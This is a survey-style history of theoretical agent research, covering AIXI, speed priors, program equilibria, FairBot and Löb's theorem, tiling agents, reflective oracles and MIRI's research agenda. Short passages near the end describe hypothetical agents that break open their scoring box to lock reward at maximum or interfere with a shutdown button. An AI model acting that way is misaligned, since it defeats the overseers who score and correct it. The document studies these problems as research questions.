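Another problem with Hutter's original definition of AIXI is that it counts only rewards in futures that never end. Some environment programs stop producing output, which one can think of as the world ending. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, while another gives 0.01 and no later rewards in a world that continues. The original AIXI chooses the 0.01. Leike and Hutter's revised definition fixes this by counting every reward the agent receives, and it also makes the near-optimal agent limit computable.

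They proposed that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, since otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes limit computability as the highest level of difficulty that an ordinary machine can approach. The requirement ruled out AIXI as Hutter had first defined it for an infinite future. But it is still weak, since the owner of a limit computable agent may never know that the agent has settled on an action.

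### Searching all programs within a budget

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a way to search through all programs for solutions to problems whose answers are easy to check. Levin search runs every program at once, so it doesn't get stuck on one that never stops. It gives a program of ℓ bits about 2^(−ℓ) of the machine's time and checks each answer that comes out. Chedid (2017) states in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* that if the fastest program for the problem is ℓ bits long and takes time t, including the time to check its answer, the search takes at most about 2^ℓ × t.

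The program's length ℓ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so 2^ℓ is a constant. If any program can solve Sudoku puzzles of every size in polynomial time, Levin search can too. Levin search is therefore optimal if we ignore constant factors, as complexity theory usually does. But if the best program is 100 bits long, the constant is about 10³⁰.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) reduced the multiplying factor to 5. Hutter's algorithm searches through mathematical proofs for programs shown to solve the problem within a known time, and runs the one with the best time bound. It also works on problems whose answers are hard to check. The time spent searching for proofs is added to the running time instead of multiplying it, but it grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a 1,000-bit proof, the search takes more than 10³⁰⁰ steps.

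Hutter used a similar proof search in AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that competes with all programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle. He first considered putting these limits on the environment programs and leaving the planning unchanged. He rejected this because the agent would only be guaranteed to beat agents that plan by brute force, and a brute-force chess program given reasonable time plays very badly.

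AIXItl chooses among programs that are complete agents. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. To rule out inflated estimates, AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a set length and keeps only the programs whose estimates provably never exceed what AIXI's own prior would justify. In each cycle it runs all the remaining programs for t steps and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl's estimates are at least as high as those of any program that fits the length and time limits and has a short enough proof. AIXItl excludes programs without such a proof, even if they would perform well.

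AIXItl is computable because the limits leave a finite number of programs to run, each for a finite time. Running it is still infeasible, because each additional bit of program length doubles the number of programs. The time per cycle is of order t × 2^l. For 100-bit programs, which are only as long as about 12 letters of text, that is about 10³⁰ × t, so each action takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ years even if t is a microsecond. For one-kilobyte programs, the time is about 10²⁴⁶⁶ × t. The initial search for proofs takes longer still, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

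AIXItl needs about 2^l × t steps to match programs that run for t steps. For a fixed l, the factor 2^l is constant, but it is far too large to satisfy Russell and Subramanian. Hutter expected that removing the factor without giving up universality would "almost certainly be a very difficult task". He considered reducing AI to "(mere) computational questions" progress, but most of the difficulty of building an agent may lie in those questions.

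### Penalising slow explanations

In 2002, Jürgen Schmidhuber instead changed the prior, introducing a speed prior that gives low probability to data that take a long time to compute. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study his prior and a variant that is easier to describe, in which a program of length ℓ that takes t steps gets the weight 2^(−ℓ)/t. Doubling a program's running time therefore halves its weight, as does adding one bit to its length.

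Suppose a 20-bit program needs 2³⁰ steps (about a billion) to print the data, and a 30-bit program needs 2¹⁰ (about a thousand). Solomonoff's prior gives the shorter program 1,024 times the weight of the faster one, while the speed prior favours the faster program by the same factor. Under the speed prior, data that no program can print within a million steps have a total probability of at most one in a million.

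The variant predicts almost as well as Solomonoff's method if a polynomial-time program can estimate the source's probabilities to within a constant factor. If the source is also deterministic, the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Unlike Solomonoff's prior, the variant is computable. The best upper bound Filan and colleagues proved for computing it is doubly exponential time (the exponent itself grows exponentially), and they also proved that polynomial time is not enough. Schmidhuber's original prior takes at most exponential time, but more than polynomial time. When a polynomial-time program generates the data, polynomial time is enough for Schmidhuber's prior and exponential time is enough for the variant.

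A version of Turing's argument shows why no such predictor can be fast on all data. Suppose a polynomial-time program could make the variant's predictions. Another polynomial-time program could then run it and output the opposite of each prediction. The predictor would be wrong every time on a sequence where it is supposed to make very few mistakes. So a predictor that learns every polynomial-time sequence cannot itself run in polynomial time. The same argument applies at every level of computing power, so no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Discussing AIXItl, Hutter similarly doubted that any agent limited to t steps could match all others with that limit. Researchers later built priors that run in polynomial time, but they had to accept weaker guarantees.

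The speed prior also doesn't account for the time an agent spends thinking. It penalises explanations of the data that take longer to compute, but not the time the predictor takes to weigh them. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber applied the prior to physics by assuming that the history of the universe is a sample from it. That assumption is about the universe and doesn't require the predictor to be fast.

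### An approximation that ran

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built the first version of AIXI that could run in a reasonable time, described in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. They replaced both of AIXI's parts, planning and learning, with methods that need less computation. Exact planning has to examine every combination of actions and responses, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of cycles ahead. Their agent instead samples possible futures at random, spending more of its samples on actions that have looked good so far. This method extends UCT, a search method from 2006.

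Instead of the set of all programs, the agent learns with a much smaller set of models called prediction suffix trees. Each tree predicts the next bit from the bits just before it, and the values of those bits determine how many of them are used. Context tree weighting, an algorithm from 1995, averages over all trees up to a maximum depth D, giving larger trees less weight. According to a shorter paper on the same agent, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), the time to process each new experience grows only in proportion to D, even though the number of possible trees is enormous.

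Veness and colleagues reported encouraging results on various problems with randomness and hidden information. They concluded that AIXI can motivate practical algorithms and compared its role to the minimax principle's, which defines the best move in a game without giving a practical way to find it.

The experiment is weaker evidence that AIXI is a good guide to efficient agents. The theory supplied two parts to approximate and a preference for simple models. But the time savings came from sampling and from the restriction to suffix trees, and the theory does not specify which restrictions are good. The guarantee also became narrower. The agent predicts well if some tree in its set is a good model of the environment, whereas AIXI's set includes every computable environment.

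### Bad priors

The choice of universal machine matters little for Solomonoff's predictor, but it can determine how AIXI behaves. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how to construct, for any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions), a universal machine that makes AIXI follow that policy.

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The altered prior puts about 99% of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The remaining 1% goes to an ordinary universal prior. An agent with this prior expects at most about 0.01 from any departure, so it follows the policy as long as the policy is worth more than that. It never corrects its beliefs about departing, because this environment looks the same as the normal one until the agent departs. Leike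 and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the chosen policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI with this prior also gets a third of the bits right, while flipping a coin would get half right. More computing power would not help, because the agent already makes the best possible use of its prior.

The altered machine can run any of the original machine's programs with only about seven extra bits of code. For Solomonoff's predictor, this adds less than 3 to the bound on total squared error. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so the data eventually correct a bad prior. But an agent sees only the consequences of its own actions, so a bad prior can keep it from ever taking the action that would reveal its mistake.

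This undermined the known arguments that AIXI is optimal. One of them used Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by Solomonoff's prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the same universal machine defines both the agent and the test. If the machines differ, AIXI can score close to the lowest possible, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the highest.

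Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that *every* policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that follows the policy at a certain point and 0 forever to one that does not, so no rival does at least as well everywhere. They concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

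A defender of AIXI could reply that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require that a natural machine and a reference machine each run the other's programs with little extra code, but then someone has to choose the reference machine. The theorems show that AIXI's definition does not guarantee that it will behave well, though they do not show that it would behave badly with an ordinary programming language as its universal machine.

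A common remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would under its prior alone, as Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does. Whichever universal machine BayesExp uses, its value approaches, on average over time, the best available from its current situation. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a limit computable agent based on it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends another form of exploration, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. But exploration can be dangerous, and BayesExp sometimes has to take actions that it expects will lose a great deal of reward. An agent can also meet the standard of approaching the best available value by walking into a trap, because the best reward available inside may be close to nothing. Leike and Hutter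 left open what a good standard would be.

### Free thought in a separate world

AIXI helped researchers see the problem of bad priors because its definition rules out other explanations for failure. When an ordinary learning program performs badly, it may have needed more time or a larger set of hypotheses. AIXI has unlimited time and considers every computable environment, so neither limit can explain its failures.

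The same assumption obscures the consequences of taking time to think. In Hutter's model the environment waits for the agent's action, however long that takes to compute. Horvitz's intensive-care program had to stop calculating because the patient was getting worse, but AIXI's patient would stay the same until the calculation was over. Such an agent never has to decide whether a question is worth thinking about. AIXItl limits the computation time of each candidate program, but there is no penalty for using time within that limit, or for the time AIXItl spends running all the candidates.

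Hutter's example of encryption shows how much AIXI leaves out by ignoring computation time. Anyone who can find the two prime factors of a large public number can read messages encrypted with RSA. The rule for doing so takes few bits to write down, so AIXI needs little data to learn it, and the very long time that factoring would take does not matter. Hutter described this "separation of data efficiency from computation time efficiency" as one of the key insights that made an elegant theory possible. But it also means the theory cannot represent a secret that depends on a computation being hard, or a weak agent protecting itself from a stronger one, as in Ben-Porath's games.

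The model also places the agent outside its world. Agent and environment are separate machines that exchange messages, and neither can access the other's working memory. Nothing in the environment can damage or rewrite the agent's program. Hutter acknowledged that a real robot, by contrast, needs some built-in ability to survive, because it may work perfectly until its battery is almost flat and then stop for good, with too little time to learn that it should have recharged.

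Incomputability makes this separation harder to repair. AIXI considers only environments that a program can compute or approximate from below, but an environment that contains AIXI has an incomputable part. When two AIXI agents interact, each is therefore outside the set of environments the other considers, and the guarantees about learning no longer apply. The missing condition, which game theorists call a grain of truth, is that an agent's prior gives some weight to its actual environment, including the other agents in it. Alignment researchers later restored this condition with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about machines that use the same oracle.

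## Agents that search for proofs, 2004 to 2016

AIXI cannot represent another agent as powerful as itself, but game theorists had already described players who can inspect each other completely. In the 1980s the economist Ken Binmore imagined a game in which two programs exchange source code before they play. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) worked out which outcomes are stable in such games. Alignment researchers then replaced his simple programs with ones that search for mathematical proofs about each other, which turned questions about cooperation and trust into questions about self-reference.

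### Programs that read each other

In Tennenholtz's games, each player submits a program that can read the source code of the others before it outputs an action. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player would gain by submitting a different one.

Tennenholtz's example is two people who each decide whether to let the public use their disk space. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Here, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both cooperate and get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even if the game lasts only one round.

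The same trick supports many other outcomes, including ones that favor either player. Tennenholtz proved that if the players' strategies give each player at least as much as the others can't stop that player from getting, some program equilibrium produces those strategies. In the disk-space game, each player can always get at least 1 by defecting. The players could therefore both submit a program under which the first always cooperates and the second cooperates half the time, so that the first earns 1.5 on average and the second earns 4. Neither gains by changing programs, because the other would then defect.

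This requires little computing power. Tennenholtz's programs contain no loops, so they always stop, and comparing two texts takes time proportional to their length. Fortnow (2009), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allowed programs of any kind and reduced each player's payoff according to the computation time used. He still proved that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria.

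Two copies of Tennenholtz's program stop cooperating if one programmer adds a comment or renames a variable. A better program would cooperate with any program that behaves the same way it does, but no program can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, since that would solve the halting problem. A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy its move, but if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever stops.

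*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids the endless loop by making the program cooperate immediately with some small probability and simulate its opponent otherwise. If that probability is 1 in 100, a chain of simulations between two such programs ends after about 100 levels on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) describes such programs as relatively robust because they respond the same way to any two opponents that behave the same. The alignment researchers who had taken up the problem a few years earlier used proofs instead.

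### FairBot and Löb's theorem

At a workshop in April 2013, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on AI alignment, studied a program called FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) reports the results. FairBot's proofs start from Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express statements about what programs do.

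If everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It is less obvious what happens when FairBot meets another FairBot. Both programs cooperating looks consistent, but so does both defecting. The logician Martin Löb published the theorem that settles the matter in 1955. For any theory T that includes PA:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

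By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves P, then P" only for statements P that T can prove anyway. This may be surprising, since "if T proves P, then P" only expresses confidence in T's proofs. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this strength proves its own consistency. Suppose T proved "if T proves P, then P" but did not prove P. Then adding "not P" to T as an axiom would give a consistent theory. This new theory could prove "T does not prove P" from "not P". But T fails to prove P exactly when the new theory is consistent, so the new theory would prove its own consistency, contradicting Gödel's theorem.

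Now take two FairBots written by different programmers. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Write □X for "PA proves X". PA proves each of these lines:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
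3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

Since PA proves both A and B, each program's search succeeds, and both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. The proof doesn't depend on how the programs are written, so FairBots in different programming languages also cooperate. They can also use different axioms, as long as both sets are strong enough to carry out this argument. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses FairBot as its example of a program equilibrium.

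The programs cooperate rather than defect because FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. A program with the opposite rule defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and cooperates otherwise. By the same five-line argument, two copies of this program both defect, so Löb's theorem doesn't by itself lead to cooperation.

FairBot as defined is not a runnable program. It can cooperate as soon as it finds a proof, but before it defects it has to know that no proof exists, which in general takes a halting oracle. Barasz and colleagues point out that a finite version could check every proof up to some length N and would still cooperate with its copy if N were large enough. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) later proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with such limits.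 But these agents still have to search for a proof of limited length, which is the problem from Gödel's letter to von Neumann, and nobody knows a fast method for it.

### PrudentBot and the search for a best agent

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so earns 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake, because many things in the world behave like CooperateBot without deserving anything in return. Their example is a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could have mutated and made the person much sicker, but did not. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus has cooperated, but people don't feel obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

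PrudentBot therefore cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that defects against everyone. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it.

PrudentBot searches for the second proof in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Suppose the opponent is FairBot. To show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to show that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but it cannot rule out that it also proves the opposite, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. PA+1 can rule it out. FairBot therefore passes the second test, and the Löbian argument leads both programs to cooperate.

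The table shows what the program in each row does against each opponent.

| Program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates only with identical text | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Barasz and colleagues call FairBot and PrudentBot modal agents. A modal agent decides by checking whether it can prove certain statements about how its opponent acts against it or against simpler modal agents. Although these agents may search through infinitely many proofs, an ordinary algorithm can calculate the result of any match between two of them. Two of the researchers wrote a program that did this and used it to check the paper's results.

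They proved that an agent like PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats some third program. Suppose an agent checks only whether its opponent provably cooperates with it, and suppose the agent provably cooperates with FairBot. Then FairBot provably cooperates in return, so the agent can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot and has to cooperate with CooperateBot too.

They also looked for a best modal agent, but found several obstacles. If two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, then another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot does better against TrollBot than PrudentBot does. Another obstacle comes from variants of FairBot that search for proofs in PA+K, a theory built from PA in K steps, each of which adds the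 axiom that the previous theory is consistent. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with these variants once K is large enough. A modal agent reasons from a fixed set of axioms, which limits what it can predict even with unlimited time.

Barasz and colleagues called their assumptions artificial, especially the perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and acknowledged that even the finite versions of their agents might need intractably long computations. They did not conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in real Prisoner's Dilemmas.

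### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem lets two FairBots cooperate, but it also makes it hard for an agent to trust another agent that reasons the same way. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studied this problem for AI systems that rewrite themselves or build new ones. An agent "tiles" if it approves building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats across generations.

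An agent cannot decide whether to trust a more intelligent successor by predicting everything it would do, because then the successor would not be more intelligent. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call reasoning about smarter agents without predicting each action "Vingean reflection", after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The agent needs a general argument for trusting its successor, for example that the successor acts only on sound reasoning and will therefore act well.

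Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some theory T, that the action achieves its goal. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. The agent knows that if the successor takes action b, then T proves "b achieves the goal". To trust the successor, the agent has to conclude that b really does achieve the goal. So for every action b, T would have to prove:

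If T proves "b achieves the goal", then b achieves the goal.

T would then prove, by Löb's theorem, that every possible action achieves the goal, including actions that obviously prevent it. If T proved for every statement, and not only for those about actions, that the statement is true if T proves it, then T would also prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". It would then prove 0 = 1 by Löb's theorem, and every other statement from that contradiction. An agent with a consistent theory therefore cannot use this argument to approve a successor that uses the same theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle.

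One workaround is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, because the axioms of T₁₀₀ state that whatever T₉₉ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₉₈. After 100 generations, the latest agent uses T₀ and can no longer approve a successor this way. Each new version also reasons from weaker axioms than the last, even though the purpose of rewriting an AI is usually to improve it.

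Another workaround, called parametric polymorphism, lets the successor use the same theory as the agent. The theory refers to a number κ without specifying its value, and the agent trusts its successors only for a number of steps that depends on κ. According to a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, the drawback is that the agent's goal has to be something like keeping the world safe for at least κ steps. The agent cannot rule out that its successors' reasoning will be inconsistent after that, but such an inconsistency would not affect whether this goal is met.

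It is unclear how far the obstacle depends on requiring proof. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that it may look like a by-product of formal logic, but reply that many of the same difficulties appear in early systems that assign probabilities to logical statements. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), however, cites Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. It outlines results in which agents that maximise expected utility do approve similar successors. Such an agent needs only a high enough expected value from trusting its successor's conclusions, not certainty that they are true.

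### Oracles for agents that predict each other

A further problem arises when two agents predict each other exactly. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates it with matching pennies, a game in which the first player wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power that know each other's source code. If the first is going to show heads, the second can predict this and show tails. But the first can predict that too, and would show tails instead. No pair of actions is consistent with both players predicting correctly. Giving both players a halting oracle would not help, because neither could use it to predict an opponent with the same oracle.

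Game theorists solve matching pennies by letting the players choose at random, but they have to list the players separately from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted an agent to treat other agents as an ordinary part of its environment. They therefore defined a reflective oracle, which answers questions of the form "does machine M output 1 with a probability greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. It may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

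This freedom resolves the paradox that Turing used. Consider a machine that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any constant answer would be wrong, because the machine would never output 1 if the oracle always answered yes, and would always output 1 if the oracle always answered no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

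An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, which the agent values at 1 and 0.75. The agent asks the oracle whether a machine outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, where the machine is built to output 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This formula exceeds one half exactly when action 1 is better. The oracle answers no, so the agent takes action 0.

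In matching pennies, each player's best move depends on what the other does, and both consult the same oracle. If the oracle made the first player more likely to show heads than tails, the second would always show tails, and the first would then do better with tails. The oracle's answers are consistent only if both players show heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it.

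### A grain of truth

Reflective oracles also made it possible for learning agents to include each other among their hypotheses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to explain the difficulty. Each policy in the example cooperates until some round t, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A player who is unsure which of these policies the opponent is using does best by following one of them. Two such players therefore give some weight to the policy the other is actually using, and they reach an equilibrium.

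If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, the best response to the set is no longer in it. Each player may then be doing something the other considers impossible. This is typical, because finding the best response to every policy in a set usually takes more computing power than running the policies themselves.

Leike and colleagues solved the problem by using the set of policies that a machine with a reflective oracle can carry out. This set contains all computable policies and the policies of agents that learn about the whole set and respond optimally. When the agents know the rules of their environment and only have to learn about each other, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. When they also have to learn about the environment, agents that maximise expected reward can fail, like AIXI with a bad prior, because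 they never try an action that looks dangerous. Agents that use Thompson sampling still converge to an approximate equilibrium in any computable environment. But an equilibrium need not be a good outcome. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that two such agents might never cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, since constant defection is also an equilibrium.

Leike and colleagues also proved that a limit computable reflective oracle exists. Their algorithm lists provisional answers to the first k questions, checks them by running each machine for k steps, and extends the list with more questions and greater precision. If it finds an inconsistency, it goes back and tries another list. A reflective oracle is weaker than a halting oracle because its random answers hide the information needed to decide whether programs stop.

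*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the solution to every computable game, but it also identifies an assumption that is hard to justify, that all the players use the same oracle. Sharing an oracle coordinates the players before they start to learn about each other. For example, suppose two drivers approach each other, and each can drive on the left or the right. Both driving on the left and both driving on the right are equilibria. One reflective oracle produces the first and another produces the second, so drivers who consulted different oracles could crash.

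### The problems in MIRI's agenda

Soares and Fallenstein's agenda describes the problems that MIRI wanted to solve, which go beyond proofs and self-reference. They chose problems that few others were studying, that would be risky to leave to AI systems, and on which they thought progress was possible before anyone had built a smarter-than-human AI. Most of these problems would exist even if an agent had unlimited computing power.

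| Topic | Problem | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| World-models | Learning about a world that contains the agent | Either way, in different forms |
| World-models | Finding the objects a goal refers to | Either way |
| Decision theory | Evaluating actions the agent will not take | Either way, in different forms |
| Logical uncertainty | Judging facts the agent has not had time to derive | Only with limited computation |
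| Logical uncertainty | Judging statements that no proof can settle | Mainly with unlimited computation |
| Vingean reflection | Trusting a successor too complex to predict | Only with limited computation |
| Vingean reflection | The Löbian obstacle | Either way, if agents require proof |
| Error tolerance | Accepting correction and shutdown | Either way |
| Value specification | Learning what people want | Either way |

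**World-models.** Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI observe the world from outside. Soares and Fallenstein ask what the corresponding problem is for an agent that the world itself contains and runs. With unlimited computation, the main difficulty is that the agent is too powerful to appear in its own hypotheses, which reflective oracles address. With limited computation, the agent is too small to model its world in full, and a reflective oracle does not make the model any smaller. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a later survey from MIRI, includes both difficulties, since embedded agents have to reason about themselves and need models that fit inside the world they describe.

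The agenda's other question about world-models hardly depends on computation. Suppose someone wants an AI to produce diamond, specified as a particular arrangement of atoms. If the AI's best model of the world is a program that simulates quantum physics, something has to determine which patterns in that program count as atoms, and running the program for longer would not do that.

A deterministic agent will take exactly one action, but to choose it the agent has to consider what would happen if it took another. If the agent can already prove which action it will take, then the premise "I take the other action" is false, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a false premise. An agent that hasn't had time to work out its own choice can at least give some probability to each action. A limit on computation therefore makes this part of decision theory easier.

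When an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, standard causal reasoning treats the copy's action as fixed and recommends defection, even though the two are certain to act alike. Soares and Fallenstein ask what should happen if the opponent runs the same algorithm in another language, or matches the agent only 98% of the time. If the agent counts the match as a consequence of its choice, cooperating is worth 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 and defecting is worth 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08. If it treats the opponent's action as fixed, defecting is always better. More computing power does not settle which calculation is right.

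**Logical uncertainty.** Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone may know every part of the machine and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because working through all the steps takes too long. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help here, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. A reasoner with unlimited time wouldn't have this problem, since it could work out where the ball goes.

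Some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor refuted in PA, even with unlimited time. Soares and Fallenstein therefore also ask what probabilities a reasoner should start with for such statements. They report that Hutter and others had defined a desirable set of probabilities, and that Will Sawin and Abram Demski had proved that no program can approximate it. This result matters for a theory of what a reasoner should eventually believe, but a reasoner with a deadline has a more immediate problem with provable statements that take too long to prove. Researchers later developed logical induction, a theory for reasoners of that kind.

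**Vingean reflection.** An agent with unlimited computation could run an ordinary successor program through every situation it might face, so the agent would not need to trust the successor in advance. The problem therefore comes from a limit on computation, but MIRI's main model of it, the tiling agent, has no such limit. The parent can search for a proof without a time limit, and the model represents the parent's ignorance only by requiring it to reason about the successor in general terms. Arbital's *Hypercomputer* explains a similar technique, which uses oracles only as a simple way to specify what each of two agents can know about the other. To represent one agent that can predict another, theorists can give the first a stronger oracle. They can give the second stronger axioms, so that it can prove things about the first without predicting it.

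Such models can represent which agent is stronger, but not how much checking the weaker one has time to do. A parent with an hour to examine its successor needs a method that finishes within the hour, and neither the tower of theories nor parametric polymorphism provides one. The Löbian obstacle remains when the agents have limited time, since Critch's version of Löb's theorem applies to them as well.

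Soares and Fallenstein want error-tolerant agents, which allow people to correct them. In their simplest example, an agent should shut down when someone presses a button, but should have no incentive to press the button itself or to stop anyone from pressing it. It is difficult to specify preferences that produce this behavior. More computing power would not remove an incentive to interfere with the button, and might help the agent find more ways to do so.

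**Value specification.** Suppose a system learns from examples in which people label happy humans as good and suffering humans as bad. Soares and Fallenstein warn that the simplest rule that fits the examples might label anything human-shaped that looks happy as good, including simple animatronic figures. Solomonoff's method would give such a rule a high weight because it is simple, and with unlimited computation the method would only apply that preference more exactly. The system needs examples that distinguish people from imitations, or a way to notice the ambiguity and ask.

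A system could also try to infer people's goals from their behaviour. One existing method assumes that the person is maximising some reward. But Simon's house seller accepts the first offer above $15,000, and an observer who assumed perfect optimisation might conclude that the seller does not care about getting more. The system would therefore need an account of how people with limited time and computing capacity make decisions, however much computing power it had itself.

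## The dispute over assuming unlimited computing power, 2013 to 2018

No computer could run most of the agents in MIRI's papers, and their designers did not expect to run them. They used unbounded analysis, which means first solving a problem for a machine with unlimited computing power and then looking for a practical method. The main defenders of this approach were Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and co-wrote the tiling paper, and Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in 2015.

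### Problems that a bigger computer would not solve

In the summer of 2015, MIRI published an essay by Soares on how it chose its problems. He divided the open problems in AI into those for which researchers know a method that would work on a large enough computer but need a faster method, and those for which they know no method, however slow. Soares thought that most AI researchers, including those who trained large neural networks, worked on the first kind, and that MIRI should work on the second.

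Computer vision belongs to the first kind. If an indestructible box displayed a picture, asked questions about it and scored the answers, a limited version of AIXI with enough computing power could learn to give the answers that score highest. The box has to be indestructible because the program looks only for a high score, and an exhaustive search would find any sequence of actions that would break the box open and lock the score at its maximum.

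For the second kind, Soares imagined a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to the internet and to robotic factories and laboratories. Its goal is to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Its programmers would have to make it build a model of the world, predict the outcome of each plan, and choose the plan that produces the most diamond.

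The obstacle, also described in MIRI's agenda, is that nothing in a hypothesis like AIXI's identifies which parts of it represent carbon atoms. This does not matter if the goal is reward, because the reward is one of the hypothesis's outputs. But to count diamonds, the machine has to look inside the hypothesis. It also has to keep counting the same thing when its model of physics changes. It might switch from a model made of atoms to one made of protons, neutrons and electrons, in which nothing is labeled "carbon". Soares wrote that nobody knew how to write such a program for a computer of any size.

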